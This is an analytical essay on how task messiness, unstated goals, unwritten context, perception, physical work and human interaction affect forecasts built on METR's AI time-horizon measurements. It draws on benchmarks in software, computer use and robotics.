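Tasks of the same kind and length can differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues read through agents' attempts at their software tasks and noticed that agents struggled most when they had no feedback on their progress or had to seek out information. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function, with a penalty for every probe. In another task, agents usually guessed how a piece of software worked and opened the document describing it only after an error. When a file had an unknown encoding, they tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that identifies it.

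Ordinary work has many such problems, so the researchers scored their tasks for messiness to find out how much it lowers success and whether AI was improving as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Kwa and colleagues chose 16 features that they expected to make real work systematically harder than their test tasks and to matter for AI agents. Two contractors at METR and one researcher marked each feature as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They did not score the single-step tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

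| Group | A task gets one point for each statement that is true of it |
|---|---|
| Resources and irreversible mistakes | Success depends on careful use of something the agent can't replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses. The agent can't easily get back to the starting point. People would quite often make an early mistake that they couldn't undo. |
| Changing surroundings | The surroundings change in important ways even if the agent does nothing. The agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused a result. |
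| Unclear scoring | A program alone doesn't decide the score. The instructions leave out part of how the work will be scored, which makes the best course of action uncertain. An answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring takes this into account. The task provides no way to check an answer along the way. |
| Other agents | An opponent exploits any weakness. The agent has to coordinate with others in real time or run several live processes at once. |
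| Novelty and realism | The agent has to gather information it couldn't have known beforehand. An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty. The agent has to modify itself or build itself a new tool. The agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks. The task comes from real work, or represents it, and nobody has simplified it. |

Some of these answers take judgment. A task counts as allowing irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak practitioner (at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field) would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowers the score that person could reach. The researchers' example of unclear causes is an agent tuning a computer system that sometimes slows down for unrelated reasons, so the agent can't tell whether its last change was to blame. Their example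 of a useless answer that meets the stated conditions is a small language model that is accurate enough but takes a minute to produce each token.

The 16 messiness features don't include how much a task depends on context, the unwritten knowledge of experienced workers, so a task can get a low messiness score and still be hard for an outsider.

### What each point costs

The tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

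In a straight-line fit across the tasks, each extra point of messiness goes with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. If length predicts 50% for a task of average messiness, the line gives about 34% for a task of the same length that scores two points higher.

(Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers divide the difference by the predicted rate. Had they done so for this plot, each point would cost 8% of the predicted rate, which is four percentage points when the prediction is 50%. Their description of the plot supports the larger figure.)

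Near a 50% success rate, a drop of 8.1 percentage points is about 0.32 in log-odds. On METR's typical success curve, making a task about one and a half times as long lowers success by the same amount.

The line has an R² of 0.25, so messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation that length leaves unexplained. Length alone accounted for about half of the variation when the reader of *How to game the METR plot* left out the single-step tasks. If messiness explains a quarter of the other half, the two together explain a little over 60%, which still leaves many tasks that are unexpectedly easy or hard for AI.

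### Messy tasks are also long

Messier tasks in METR's suite tend to take people longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores. This makes sense because the raters asked whether a feature was present anywhere in the task, and a long task has more places for it. If each hour of work had a 10% chance of containing an opportunity for an irreversible mistake, an eight-hour task would have a 57% chance of containing at least one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of why agents fail on long tasks, adds that an agent's surroundings have more time to change during a long task. A database or screen may change between when the agent plans and when it acts, and small disturbances can build up over many steps.

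The overlap between messiness and length makes their effects harder to separate. Kwa and colleagues removed the effect of length first, then estimated the effect of messiness from what remained. If messier tasks tend to be longer, the length curve already includes part of the effect of messiness, and 8.1 points is too low. For example, if the correlation between messiness and the logarithm of task length were 0.5, the full effect would be about 11 points (8.1 divided by 1 − 0.5²).

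Some long tasks in METR's suite are hard because they are messy, which makes length look more important than it is. A forecaster who uses METR's curve will therefore be too pessimistic about long, tidy tasks, such as converting a large archive from one file format to another, and too optimistic about short, messy ones, such as calming a customer whose payment has gone missing.

### Why the line can't be extended to a research paper

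A research paper with a messiness score of 9 is 5.8 points messier than the average task. If each point lowers the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, the paper's extra messiness would lower it by 47 percentage points. At a score of 15, the loss would be 96 percentage points.

These numbers can't be taken literally. The 14 models from GPT-3 to o3 for which Kwa and colleagues report HCAST results succeeded about 36% of the time on average, and subtracting 47 points from that gives a negative success rate. Log-odds avoid this problem. If each point of messiness lowers the log-odds of success by 0.32, a task with a 50% chance of success based on length alone falls to about 13% with a messiness score of 9 and about 2% with a score of 15. A task that starts at 80% falls to 38% and 8%.

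Even these gentler figures assume that each extra feature lowers success by the same amount, however many the task already has. Features could well make each other worse. An agent with only three guesses can do well if it can check each one first, and an agent that can't check may do well if it has unlimited guesses, but an agent with neither advantage would struggle. Features could also overlap, so that if nobody has said how the work will be judged, a second gap in the scoring adds little. METR's data can't show which happens because it includes no tasks above 8. The researchers describe the straight line only as a rough way to convey the size of the effect.

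Equal weights are another weakness, because a score that gives one point to each kind of gap in the instructions would treat them all as equally harmful. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with such gaps. Gaps in the goal lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points, gaps in the context by 51, and gaps in the constraints by only two. Agents that were missing a constraint usually finished the work but broke the constraint.

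### Features chosen with the models of 2025 in mind

Kwa and colleagues warn that their choice of the 16 messiness features was partly biased against the models of the time. They looked for features that seemed relevant to AI performance and expected all of them to make tasks harder. For example, they saw agents fail to look for information, which could have led them to include the need to gather information as a feature. This list will probably show a stronger link between messiness and failure than a neutral list would.

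The researchers expect adjustments for messiness to work less well for models released long before or long after their analysis. The models they tested date from May 2025 or earlier, and today's models are much stronger. A forecaster who subtracts eight percentage points from a current model's success rate for each messiness feature assumes that the model has the same weaknesses as GPT-4 and o1.

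Some of the weaknesses persist. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the harder test of computer use from June 2026, agents correctly read a screenshot and decided to close a pop-up window, but they were so slow that it had moved by the time they clicked. For other features, such as the need to gather information, nobody has measured whether the penalty is still as large as it was.

### A messier task that was easier for AI

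METR tried to study messiness directly by scrambling the names in the file search described earlier, to make the task messier. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

o1's rise from 34% to 50% may be partly luck. Kwa and colleagues made about a hundred runs across the two versions, and if they split them evenly, the 16-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. But on METR's typical curve, the increase in length from 24 to 53 minutes would have lowered the success rate from 34% to about 21%.

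The messiness score wouldn't have predicted the result either. None of its 16 features clearly covers a folder full of files named "final" and "my_file", though most people would call that a mess. People rely on good file names to decide where to look, but an agent can search the text of every file at once, so this kind of mess hinders people much more than AI.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out long tasks on behalf of patients, has a similar result. Varying how much friction agents met moved the completion rates of two models in opposite directions, by 2.1 percentage points for Muse Spark and 7.8 for Gemini Flash. The paper suggests that an obstacle sometimes gives an agent useful information or sends it along a different route. The number of steps needed to complete a task also predicted its difficulty better than the benchmark's own difficulty score, so a simple measure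 of size can work better than rating tasks for features that seem hard.

### Witkin's objection and METR's answer

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI newsletter Transformer in January 2026, argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to support forecasts about jobs. Witkin relies largely on METR's own account of how the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, few tasks limit a resource or penalize a single mistake, and the environment is mostly static.

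Witkin points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Since METR designed the messiness score to capture how real work differs from its tests, Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, though it would have drawn far less attention than a chart of rapidly growing horizons.

The 30% figure combines the effects of messiness and length. It covers messy tasks of every length, and messy tasks tend to be long, so some of those failures would also have happened on tidy tasks of the same length. An employer whose long tasks are also messy cares about the combined effect, so 30% is still a fair number for that purpose.

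Witkin also criticizes the human times. METR recruited many of its testers through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. But METR also paid bonuses for speed, and Kwa and colleagues thought the payments encouraged people to guess or give up early. If all the human times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time wouldn't change.

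Kwa and colleagues at METR split their tasks by length and messiness and tracked success in each group over time. Models before GPT-4 solved none of the tasks in the messier half. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. The researchers found no sign that progress on messier tasks was much slower or was levelling off.

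If that pattern holds, messiness delays automation but doesn't prevent it. One point of messiness lowers success about as much as a little over half a doubling of task length. A task with a messiness score of 9 would need about 3.2 more doublings of the horizon than an average METR task of the same length, which would take 11 months at the current pace. A task with a score of 15 would need about 6.4 more, or almost two years. These delays depend on the same doubtful extension of the line as before, but a forecaster who accepts the pattern can keep METR's growth rate and predict later dates.

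### How messy was the messier half?

But even the messier half of the tasks was tidy by the standards of real work. The average score across all tasks was 3.2, so the messier half can't have averaged more than 6.4, even if every other task scored zero, and in practice it must have averaged well below that. Research papers score at least 9. The comparison therefore shows only that progress was similar on tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones.

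Several kinds of mess were also missing or rare. A program scored every task, so the comparison does not cover work that people have to judge. Few tasks had changing surroundings, scarce resources or costly mistakes, so it provides little evidence about them. Five tasks required code that could withstand an adversary, but none required the agent to work with a colleague. The 40-point rise also depends on the messier tasks that take less than an hour, and few tasks that short had high messiness scores.

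METR doesn't appear to have repeated the ratings since. The published scores cover only tasks from the original suite, not the tasks METR (2026) added in January 2026. Nguyen and Fithian left messiness out of their reanalysis, so any effect it has is included in their family effects and in the unexplained part of each task's difficulty. Megan Kinniment ran the original messiness experiments. The open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 test messy work more directly than ratings of tidy tasks can.

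The best available check comes from OpenAI, whose figures cover real research work, messy parts included. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds, the rates rose by 1.05 and 1.28. On METR's typical curve, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6, so these gains equal one doubling every 3.3 to four months, close to the 3.6 months in METR's newest data. This supports METR's answer better than the original comparison does, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents and may have become better at choosing.

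Naam reads the same company's data differently by looking at the 80% horizon. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one Naam calculates for OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. Part of the gap arises because specialists work faster, perhaps up to ten times faster, than the generally skilled people METR timed. If specialists at OpenAI were ten times faster, messiness and all other causes would account for only about a threefold gap.

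Messiness could also explain why the 80% horizon in Naam's figures grew so slowly while the gains on tasks of two to eight hours kept up with METR's trend. Suppose a fifth of a company's tasks at every length have instructions too vague for an agent to act on. Success could then never rise above 80%, even on one-minute tasks, and the 50% horizon could keep doubling while the 80% horizon barely moved. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

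## Unstated goals and unwritten context

A messiness score accounts for some unstated goals but no unwritten context. Either can make a short task hard for AI, and the two need different remedies.

A task is underspecified if nobody has fully stated its goal or what would count as success. If a shop owner tells a new bookkeeper to "sort out the supplier accounts", that could mean paying overdue bills, correcting the records or finding cheaper suppliers. Context is missing when the goal is clear but nobody has written down the knowledge needed to reach it. If the owner says to pay last month's bills, the new bookkeeper might pay one supplier twice, because only the previous bookkeeper knew that this supplier sends every invoice from two offices.

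The new bookkeeper can find out what the first instruction meant by asking the owner one question. The second problem is harder, because the bookkeeper has no reason to ask about it and the owner may not know the answer.

Unstated goals and unwritten context can overlap. Kwa and colleagues describe a software maintainer who guesses a bug's cause from past bugs, finds it quickly in familiar code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix. All of this is unwritten context, but the organisation's preference is also an unstated standard of success.

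### Knowing more than we can tell

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Lessons in the theory of the motorcar, for example, can't replace a driver's skill. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) called this Polanyi's paradox and argued that it explained much of the history of computerization. Programmers had to write down the rules a computer would follow, so computers took over work whose rules people could state. Autor thought that tasks requiring adaptability, common sense and creativity would remain very hard to automate. But he also described how machines could get around the paradox by learning from human examples and inferring the rules that people follow but can't state.

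Language models have made a lot of progress by learning from examples. Nobody can write out the rules for a tactful refusal, but models have been trained on a great many refusals. So the paradox now prevents automation of fewer of the skills that many people share and display in writing.

Unwritten context still protects jobs that depend on knowledge only a few people hold. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge within organisations, gives as examples the reasons behind old design decisions, the memory of past failures, and one team's own conventions. A model can't learn these things from public examples because nobody has published them.

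Forecasts of exposure can miss this difference. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) treats tacit knowledge (the kind Polanyi described) as one reason to expect a task to resist automation, yet it ranks management among the most exposed occupations, along with science and engineering. That may be right about managers' general skills, but a general description of a manager's tasks doesn't show how much the work depends on knowing a particular company.

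### Five minutes or 81?

Context also makes task length ambiguous. In METR's experiment with its own codebase, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, one issue was that a charting program stopped with an error because it couldn't find an image file. A maintainer fixed it in five minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes got full marks.

Kwa and colleagues gave the same issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, whose time horizons were about 9, 29 and 39 minutes. Maintainers then scored the results from 0 to 1, as they would review a colleague's work. Three of the issues had each taken maintainers five minutes and contractors 69 to 93 minutes. On METR's typical success curve, the three models should average 77% on five-minute tasks and 26% on tasks that take as long as the contractors took. They averaged 0.39, closer to the estimate based on the contractors' times.

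The evidence is thin because it covers only three issues and the scores include partial credit. On the chart error alone, o1 averaged 0.875, about what one would expect on a five-minute task.

The match with contractors' times may also be partly coincidence. Contractors lost time because they didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what a standard statistical method was. The models had this knowledge but struggled with the larger codebase. In a trade where outsiders already know the tools, outsiders' times might be a worse guide to what is hard for AI.

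If the match holds, a forecaster who compares METR's horizons with an employer's time records has to correct for a factor of 5 to 18. That takes 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the horizon, or 8 to 15 months at the current pace. The order of tasks can shift too. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, so a fourfold difference between two issues for insiders was only a 1.4-fold difference for outsiders. (The contractor's fix for the second issue scored only 0.25, so a good one would have taken longer.)

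### Taking information away

Several research groups have removed part of a task's instructions while keeping the task the same, which shows how much the missing information hurts performance.

Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts for GDPval's professional tasks to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format the client expected. Experts judged GPT-5's work to be worse with the shorter prompts, and the model had particular trouble working out the context. It is unclear how often real assignments are this vague. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's original tasks as well specified by the standards of real work, but GDPval deliberately excludes work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge.

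*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) measured how much missing information lowers success on software tasks. GPT-5 rewrote bug reports to remove one to three kinds of information, such as the error message or the expected behaviour. Across 700 cases, an open model's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. On METR's typical curve, making a task almost three times as long would have the same effect. A developer who could ask a colleague for the error message would lose a few minutes.

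*AM-Bench* compares different kinds of gap in tasks. Each of its 48 tasks has one complete version and six in which something is vague or missing, and it tested 20 combinations of model and agent software three times on every version. It uses "context" to mean inputs, data sources and operating details, which is broader than unwritten knowledge.

| What the instructions lack | Success when it is vague | Success when it is absent | Estimated success when it is absent but someone answers the agent's questions |
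|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete instructions, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. Removing the goal therefore lowered their success rate as much as making the task about 38 times longer would on METR's typical curve. But a longer horizon won't necessarily make up for a missing goal as it would for a longer task, because an agent that can do longer tasks may search and guess better but still can't know a goal that nobody has stated.

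The results also raise doubts about whether scores on tasks with complete instructions carry over to tasks without them. Two OpenAI models led the five models in *AM-Bench* when the instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth on average when something was missing. Part of this drop in rank may come from the scoring, because nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was counted as having failed.

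*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 variants, and let agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. On tasks that involve using outside software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed every original task in at least one of three attempts. It completed 47% of the variants when it could not ask questions and 78% when it could.

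Those drops are partly due to how Pu and colleagues chose the variants. They started from tasks that leading models could do, and they picked half of the variants because agents had always failed them in trials. Where agents could work out the missing piece, the drop was small. Opus still completed 92% of the tasks that lacked background, such as the meaning of a term or which team should get a report, although, judging by the percentages, there were only about a dozen of these.

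These experiments all removed information that had been written down and that a simulated user could read out. They show what happens when someone forgets to pass on an instruction, but reveal much less about knowledge that nobody has put into words.

### Whether agents ask

People who lack information can ask for it, so the effect of these gaps depends heavily on whether agents do the same. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), agents tried to fix 500 software issues that GPT-4o had shortened, and they didn't ask questions unless told to. When they had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Most models were also poor at telling a complete request from an incomplete one.

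Later models vary widely in how often they ask questions. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its runs on the tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any on the software tasks. Asking more often produced larger total gains but smaller gains per question.

The agent also has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. When the instructions described the user as a supervisor waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 and recovered about a third less of the lost work. An employer who wants to free someone from a task is more like the executive.

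Training AI agents to ask clarifying questions seems to work fairly well. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worthwhile, which asked one before answering in about 86% of cases where the request was vague. In *Asking What Matters*, a small model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer did as well as GPT-5 while asking three questions per task instead of five. The software around an agent also affects how often it asks. Agents in *AM-Bench* asked questions in 27% of incomplete runs with one program and in about 10% with the other three.

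In the *AM-Bench* table, questions help least when a rule is missing. By a rough calculation from the gains in that table, agents asked in about a third of the runs where the goal was missing, but in only about one in 25 where a rule was missing. An agent can tell that something is missing if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish the job without noticing that it should have left a certain file alone.

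Agents usually have no sign that unwritten context is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a case where two software components depended on an agreement that appeared nowhere in the requirements or the code the agent could read. The agent confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test. Nothing it could see suggested it should look further, so a better habit of asking questions would not have helped much.

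### Is context only a cost of deployment?

One view is that providing context is part of the work of deploying AI, like setting up a new employee's accounts, and that access to files, records and memory will supply it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes that companies write what their staff know into small sets of instructions that agents load as needed. Senior staff would have to spend time writing these, but every copy of the agent could then use them, whereas each new employee has to learn the same things again.

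Experts may not even have to write down what they know for AI to use it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), AI models wrote notes on experts' knowledge after reading their conversations. The notes improved later answers more than the experts' own accounts of their knowledge did, and also helped novices. This fits Autor's suggestion that machines could get around Polanyi's paradox by learning from examples, since experts may reveal in their work what they cannot explain.

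This only works if the knowledge leaves a trace. *Hivemind* gives ordinary reasons why much of it doesn't. Employees don't know who would benefit from what they know, nobody prompts them to share it, and they are too busy to explain it. Some hide it from colleagues on purpose. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Harry Collins and Thorne make the stronger claim that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through judgments formed in conversation within small, closed groups, which language models cannot currently reach. If so, even an AI that had read every paper in a field would lack some of the knowledge that experts use to judge those papers.

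*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates a task's technical difficulty from the difficulty of doing it inside an organisation. In its example, a human-resources employee has to determine employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these may contradict one another. Some of the information may also be confidential. Access to files would help with the handbook and the agreement, but it wouldn't settle which source should take precedence.

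Barres and colleagues argue that progress on technical tasks needn't bring equal progress on organisational ones, though they don't claim that AI can't do such work. They also argue that hardly anyone is measuring progress on organisational tasks. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 (23%) are presented as covering any of the organisational conditions they looked for. Those 118 usually represent authority as a written policy and scattered information as a set of documents to reconcile. Existing benchmarks therefore mostly test AI on context that someone has already written down, which should be the easy part according to the deployment view.

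### Learning on the job

AI might overcome the problem of unwritten context just by becoming able to do longer tasks. In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues chose one working month as the milestone for their forecast partly because new employees start to produce value after about that long. They suggested that an AI with a one-month horizon could pick up context as a person does and then handle tasks that depend on it.

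METR suggests that an agent with a one-month time horizon could learn the context of a job as a new employee does. This is plausible, but the time horizon is weak evidence for it. METR measures horizons on self-contained tasks that need little context, so a month-long horizon would show that an agent can sustain a month's work from clear instructions. Finding out what colleagues know and noticing that a convention exists are different skills, and METR's early agents were poor at seeking out information. The agent would also have to remember what it learned from one task to the next. Onboarding takes anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, so even by METR's reasoning, one month would be enough for some jobs and far too little for others.

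Unlike a new employee, AI can read years of tickets and emails in hours, and a company has to collect its records only once. Where a company already records most of its work, I expect the need for context to delay automation by months, and the delay to depend more on the company's effort than on the next doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete. Automation could take much longer at a small shop whose bookkeeper keeps everything in her head.

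Records are least useful when the missing information is a decision that nobody has made. A shop owner who asks "can we afford to hire someone?" may not have decided whether the new person would work full time or how much of the shop's savings to risk. Part of the bookkeeper's job is to identify these questions and get the owner to answer them. An agent could help a good deal by setting out the options, but asking the owner what the goal is wouldn't be enough, because the owner is still working it out.

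Estimates of task length tend to leave out the work of settling what the task is. They usually count from when someone has said what to do, so "prepare a hiring budget" might be recorded as a two-hour task even if it took a week of short conversations to settle what the budget was for. A forecaster who compares those two hours with an AI time horizon may correctly predict when AI can prepare the budget but still be wrong about when a business owner can do without a bookkeeper.

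## Perception, physical work and work with other people

In most of the tests described so far, an AI receives a written brief and produces text or code. A bookkeeper's job also includes reading faded receipts, counting the cash in the till and persuading a supplier to wait another week for payment. Each of these tasks takes a few minutes, so a forecaster who ranks tasks by length would expect AI to take them over early.

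### Short computer tasks that agents fail

*OSWorld 2.0* estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its computer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim by following a policy guide, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and reacting to a message that arrives halfway through.

The researchers compared how hard tasks were for people and for agents. They called a task easy for people if it takes under 30 minutes and hard if it takes over two hours. They called it hard for agents if the average partial score of five models was below 0.3, and easy if it was above 0.7. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 57% of the medium-length tasks and 44% of those under 30 minutes. Only 11% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for agents.

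Success still fell with task length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, at most 10% of those lasting around two and a half hours, and none of the longest. The decline looks much like the one in software. On METR's typical success curve, a model that completes 22% of half-hour tasks would complete about 7% of tasks five times as long. But the success rates are far lower than in software. Claude Opus 4.6, the version before 4.7, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, and the same curve would give it a 94% chance of completing a half-hour software task.

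Length predicts failure among long tasks because, as with messiness, a longer task is more likely to include something the agent can't do. Suppose any half hour of computer work has a 20% chance of including a step that an agent can't see properly or can't time. Such a step would then appear in 20% of half-hour tasks, 59% of two-hour tasks and 83% of four-hour tasks. A forecaster who predicts that every four-hour task will fail is right five times in six. For half-hour tasks, the forecaster has to look at the tasks themselves to find the one in five that will fail.

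When agents fail short tasks, they often fail at steps that people barely notice. An agent that works from occasional screenshots cannot reliably close a moving pop-up window or play back an edited video to check a cut. In another task, agents read the dimensions off an engineering drawing and built a support bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.

The 44% figure probably represents only four of nine quick tasks or eight of eighteen, since the published percentages match those totals. The researchers also call their thresholds illustrative. Perception can't be the whole explanation, because across all the tasks agents scored lowest where they had to infer something unstated, track many items or reconcile conflicting information. The models tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra, which may see and click much better.

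### Easy for people, hard for machines

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to get computers to play draughts or pass intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has been refining sight, balance and grip for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore find the older skills effortless and the newer ones hard, although the older ones may involve much more computation.

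The paradox is a problem for task length as a measure of difficulty, because the time a person takes reflects what is hard for people. A person can put a key in a lock in a second or two. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robots for Epoch AI, describes a robot that could do this but was about five times slower than a person. The company that built the robot reported an average success rate of around 52% across a set of similarly fiddly tasks, and had not shown that the robot could open locks it hadn't practised on.

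Rivière and Denain found that robots were already delivering food in several cities, moving goods around warehouses and inspecting underwater cables. They attribute this to how much error these tasks allow. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. An hour of driving around a warehouse may therefore be easier to automate than the few seconds it takes to pick up something fragile at the end.

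### Two minutes of coffee

METR (2026) bases its two-minute coffee-making horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one attempt to make a mug of instant coffee. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a blogger in London sent the model photographs of a flat and followed its written instructions. Claude mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a blue Thermos mug for a black French press, and a jar of cocoa for the coffee next to it. It never asked for a wide view of the kitchen, so it never saw the real kettle.

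A commenter turned this into a time horizon. By the commenter's count, Claude made three mistakes that it couldn't have recovered from without help. An experienced person might need seven minutes to make coffee with milk and sugar in an unfamiliar house, so Claude failed about once every 2.3 minutes of human work. If failures come at a constant rate, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is

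h = ln 2 × (7 / 3) ≈ 1.6 minutes

The 95% interval for the horizon ran from 33 seconds to eight minutes. If the horizon were 20 minutes, three such failures in seven minutes would happen only about 0.2% of the time. So the horizon was very probably short, even though the calculation covers one attempt by one model and assumes a constant failure rate, an assumption Ord has since given up.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other models. Another commenter repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a smaller, tidier flat and reported no real mistakes. The test also did not measure dexterity, because a person did all the lifting and pouring that a robot would have to do itself.

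### What robots could do in 2026

*LADDER* (2026) provides the cleanest measurement of how task length affects robots. Simulated robot arms moved objects around a table, and the researchers varied the number of moves from one to ten while keeping the setting and object sizes fixed. They first tested a learned policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It succeeded on 85% of one-step tasks, 27% of two-step tasks and none of the five-step tasks.

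That drop is much steeper than independent steps would predict, since two steps that each succeed 85% of the time should both succeed 73% of the time. The policy had learned from demonstrations of single steps, so an instruction with two steps was unfamiliar as well as longer. When a second model split the instruction into steps and checked each one through the camera, success rose to 58% on two-step tasks but only 8% on five-step tasks.

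Planning was a small part of the problem. The best models listed the right steps 93% of the time. Even when the simulator supplied the steps and reported when each one was finished, the learned policy completed only 30% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 62% by choosing one robot command at a time, but it had exact distances from the simulator, and the simulated clock stopped while it chose. On real robots, the researchers tested fewer systems, on tasks of up to five steps. There the learned policy alone completed between 1% and 6% of the tasks with more than one step.

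Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) uses longer and more varied work. Its 100 household chores, set in simulated houses, involve opening, pouring, wiping, cooking and slicing. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that people steering the robot by remote control took just under six minutes per chore on average. The winning system fully completed 48% of its attempts, so its horizon was very roughly six minutes of remote-controlled work. People using their own hands would probably be faster, so the horizon in METR's sense would be shorter.

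Progress was quick. On the 50 chores that appeared in both years, the 2025 winner completed 11% of the public test cases, while He and colleagues, who came second in 2026, completed 38% under a shorter time limit. On METR's typical curve, that gain corresponds to about two and a half doublings of the time horizon in roughly a year, compared with a little over three a year at the current pace in software.

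But there were 200 human demonstrations of each chore, and there would be none from a new employer's kitchen. Rivière and Denain think transfer to new objects and places is the main bottleneck for most uses of robots.

General-purpose models may need fewer demonstrations. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra practise 27 simulated chores. They then tested it in new arrangements of the same houses on 14 of these chores, chosen because their learned policy was weak on them. Astra averaged 0.64 on a score that gives credit for each goal met, against 0.11 for the policy. A typical attempt cost tens of dollars and took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events. Here too, the simulation was paused while Astra computed its next action.

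The time horizon ignores how long the AI takes, which hardly matters in software, but in physical work speed can decide whether a task is possible at all. In *Long-WAM* (2026), researchers had robots pick objects off a conveyor belt and raised its speed from 3 to 7.5 centimetres per second. One policy's success fell from 75% to zero and another's from 15% to zero, while the researchers' own system stayed at 90% or above. A faster belt gives a worker less time per object, so the task became both shorter and harder.

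A robot can also do a task much faster and succeed about as often. In *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026), a three-armed robot put a towel on a hanger in 17 of 25 attempts, taking 150 seconds when it succeeded. After a change in training, it took 84 seconds and succeeded in 19.

| Work | Time | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one to ten objects around a table (simulated) | Robots had between 20 seconds and 5.5 minutes | 62% |
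| 100 household chores (simulated) | 5.9 minutes on average for a person steering the robot | 48% |
| Sorting bricks, placing dumplings in a pan, stacking bowls (real robot) | Over 40 seconds on average | 80% to 85% |
| Putting a towel on a hanger (real robot) | 84 seconds for the robot when it succeeded | 76% |

None of these times is task length as METR defines it, because nobody timed people doing the work by hand. Success falls as the times rise across the four rows, but the tests differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence of a link between the two.

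The surroundings seem to matter more. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help and got 99.4% of them right. Commercial laundries accepted 99% of the towels that the same company's robots folded. Another company's robots successfully folded 95% of T-shirts and shorts but 75% of harder items such as jeans, and took about 20 times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that was inside out. By METR's definition, a day of folding napkins is one very short task done many times. A laundry can give a robot that whole shift long before a hotel can have one clean a single guest room, because the mess is different each time.

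### Conversations last as long as the other person needs

In work with other people, the timetable or the other person often sets how long a task takes, so its length can be a poor measure of its difficulty. A lesson often lasts 50 minutes because schools divide the day that way. A therapy session lasts about as long whether the client is bereaved or bored at work, and a negotiation ends when the other side agrees or walks out. Teaching fractions for 50 minutes is harder with a pupil who has decided not to listen than with a keen one. An AI can't shorten the lesson by thinking faster, since the pupil still needs time to learn.

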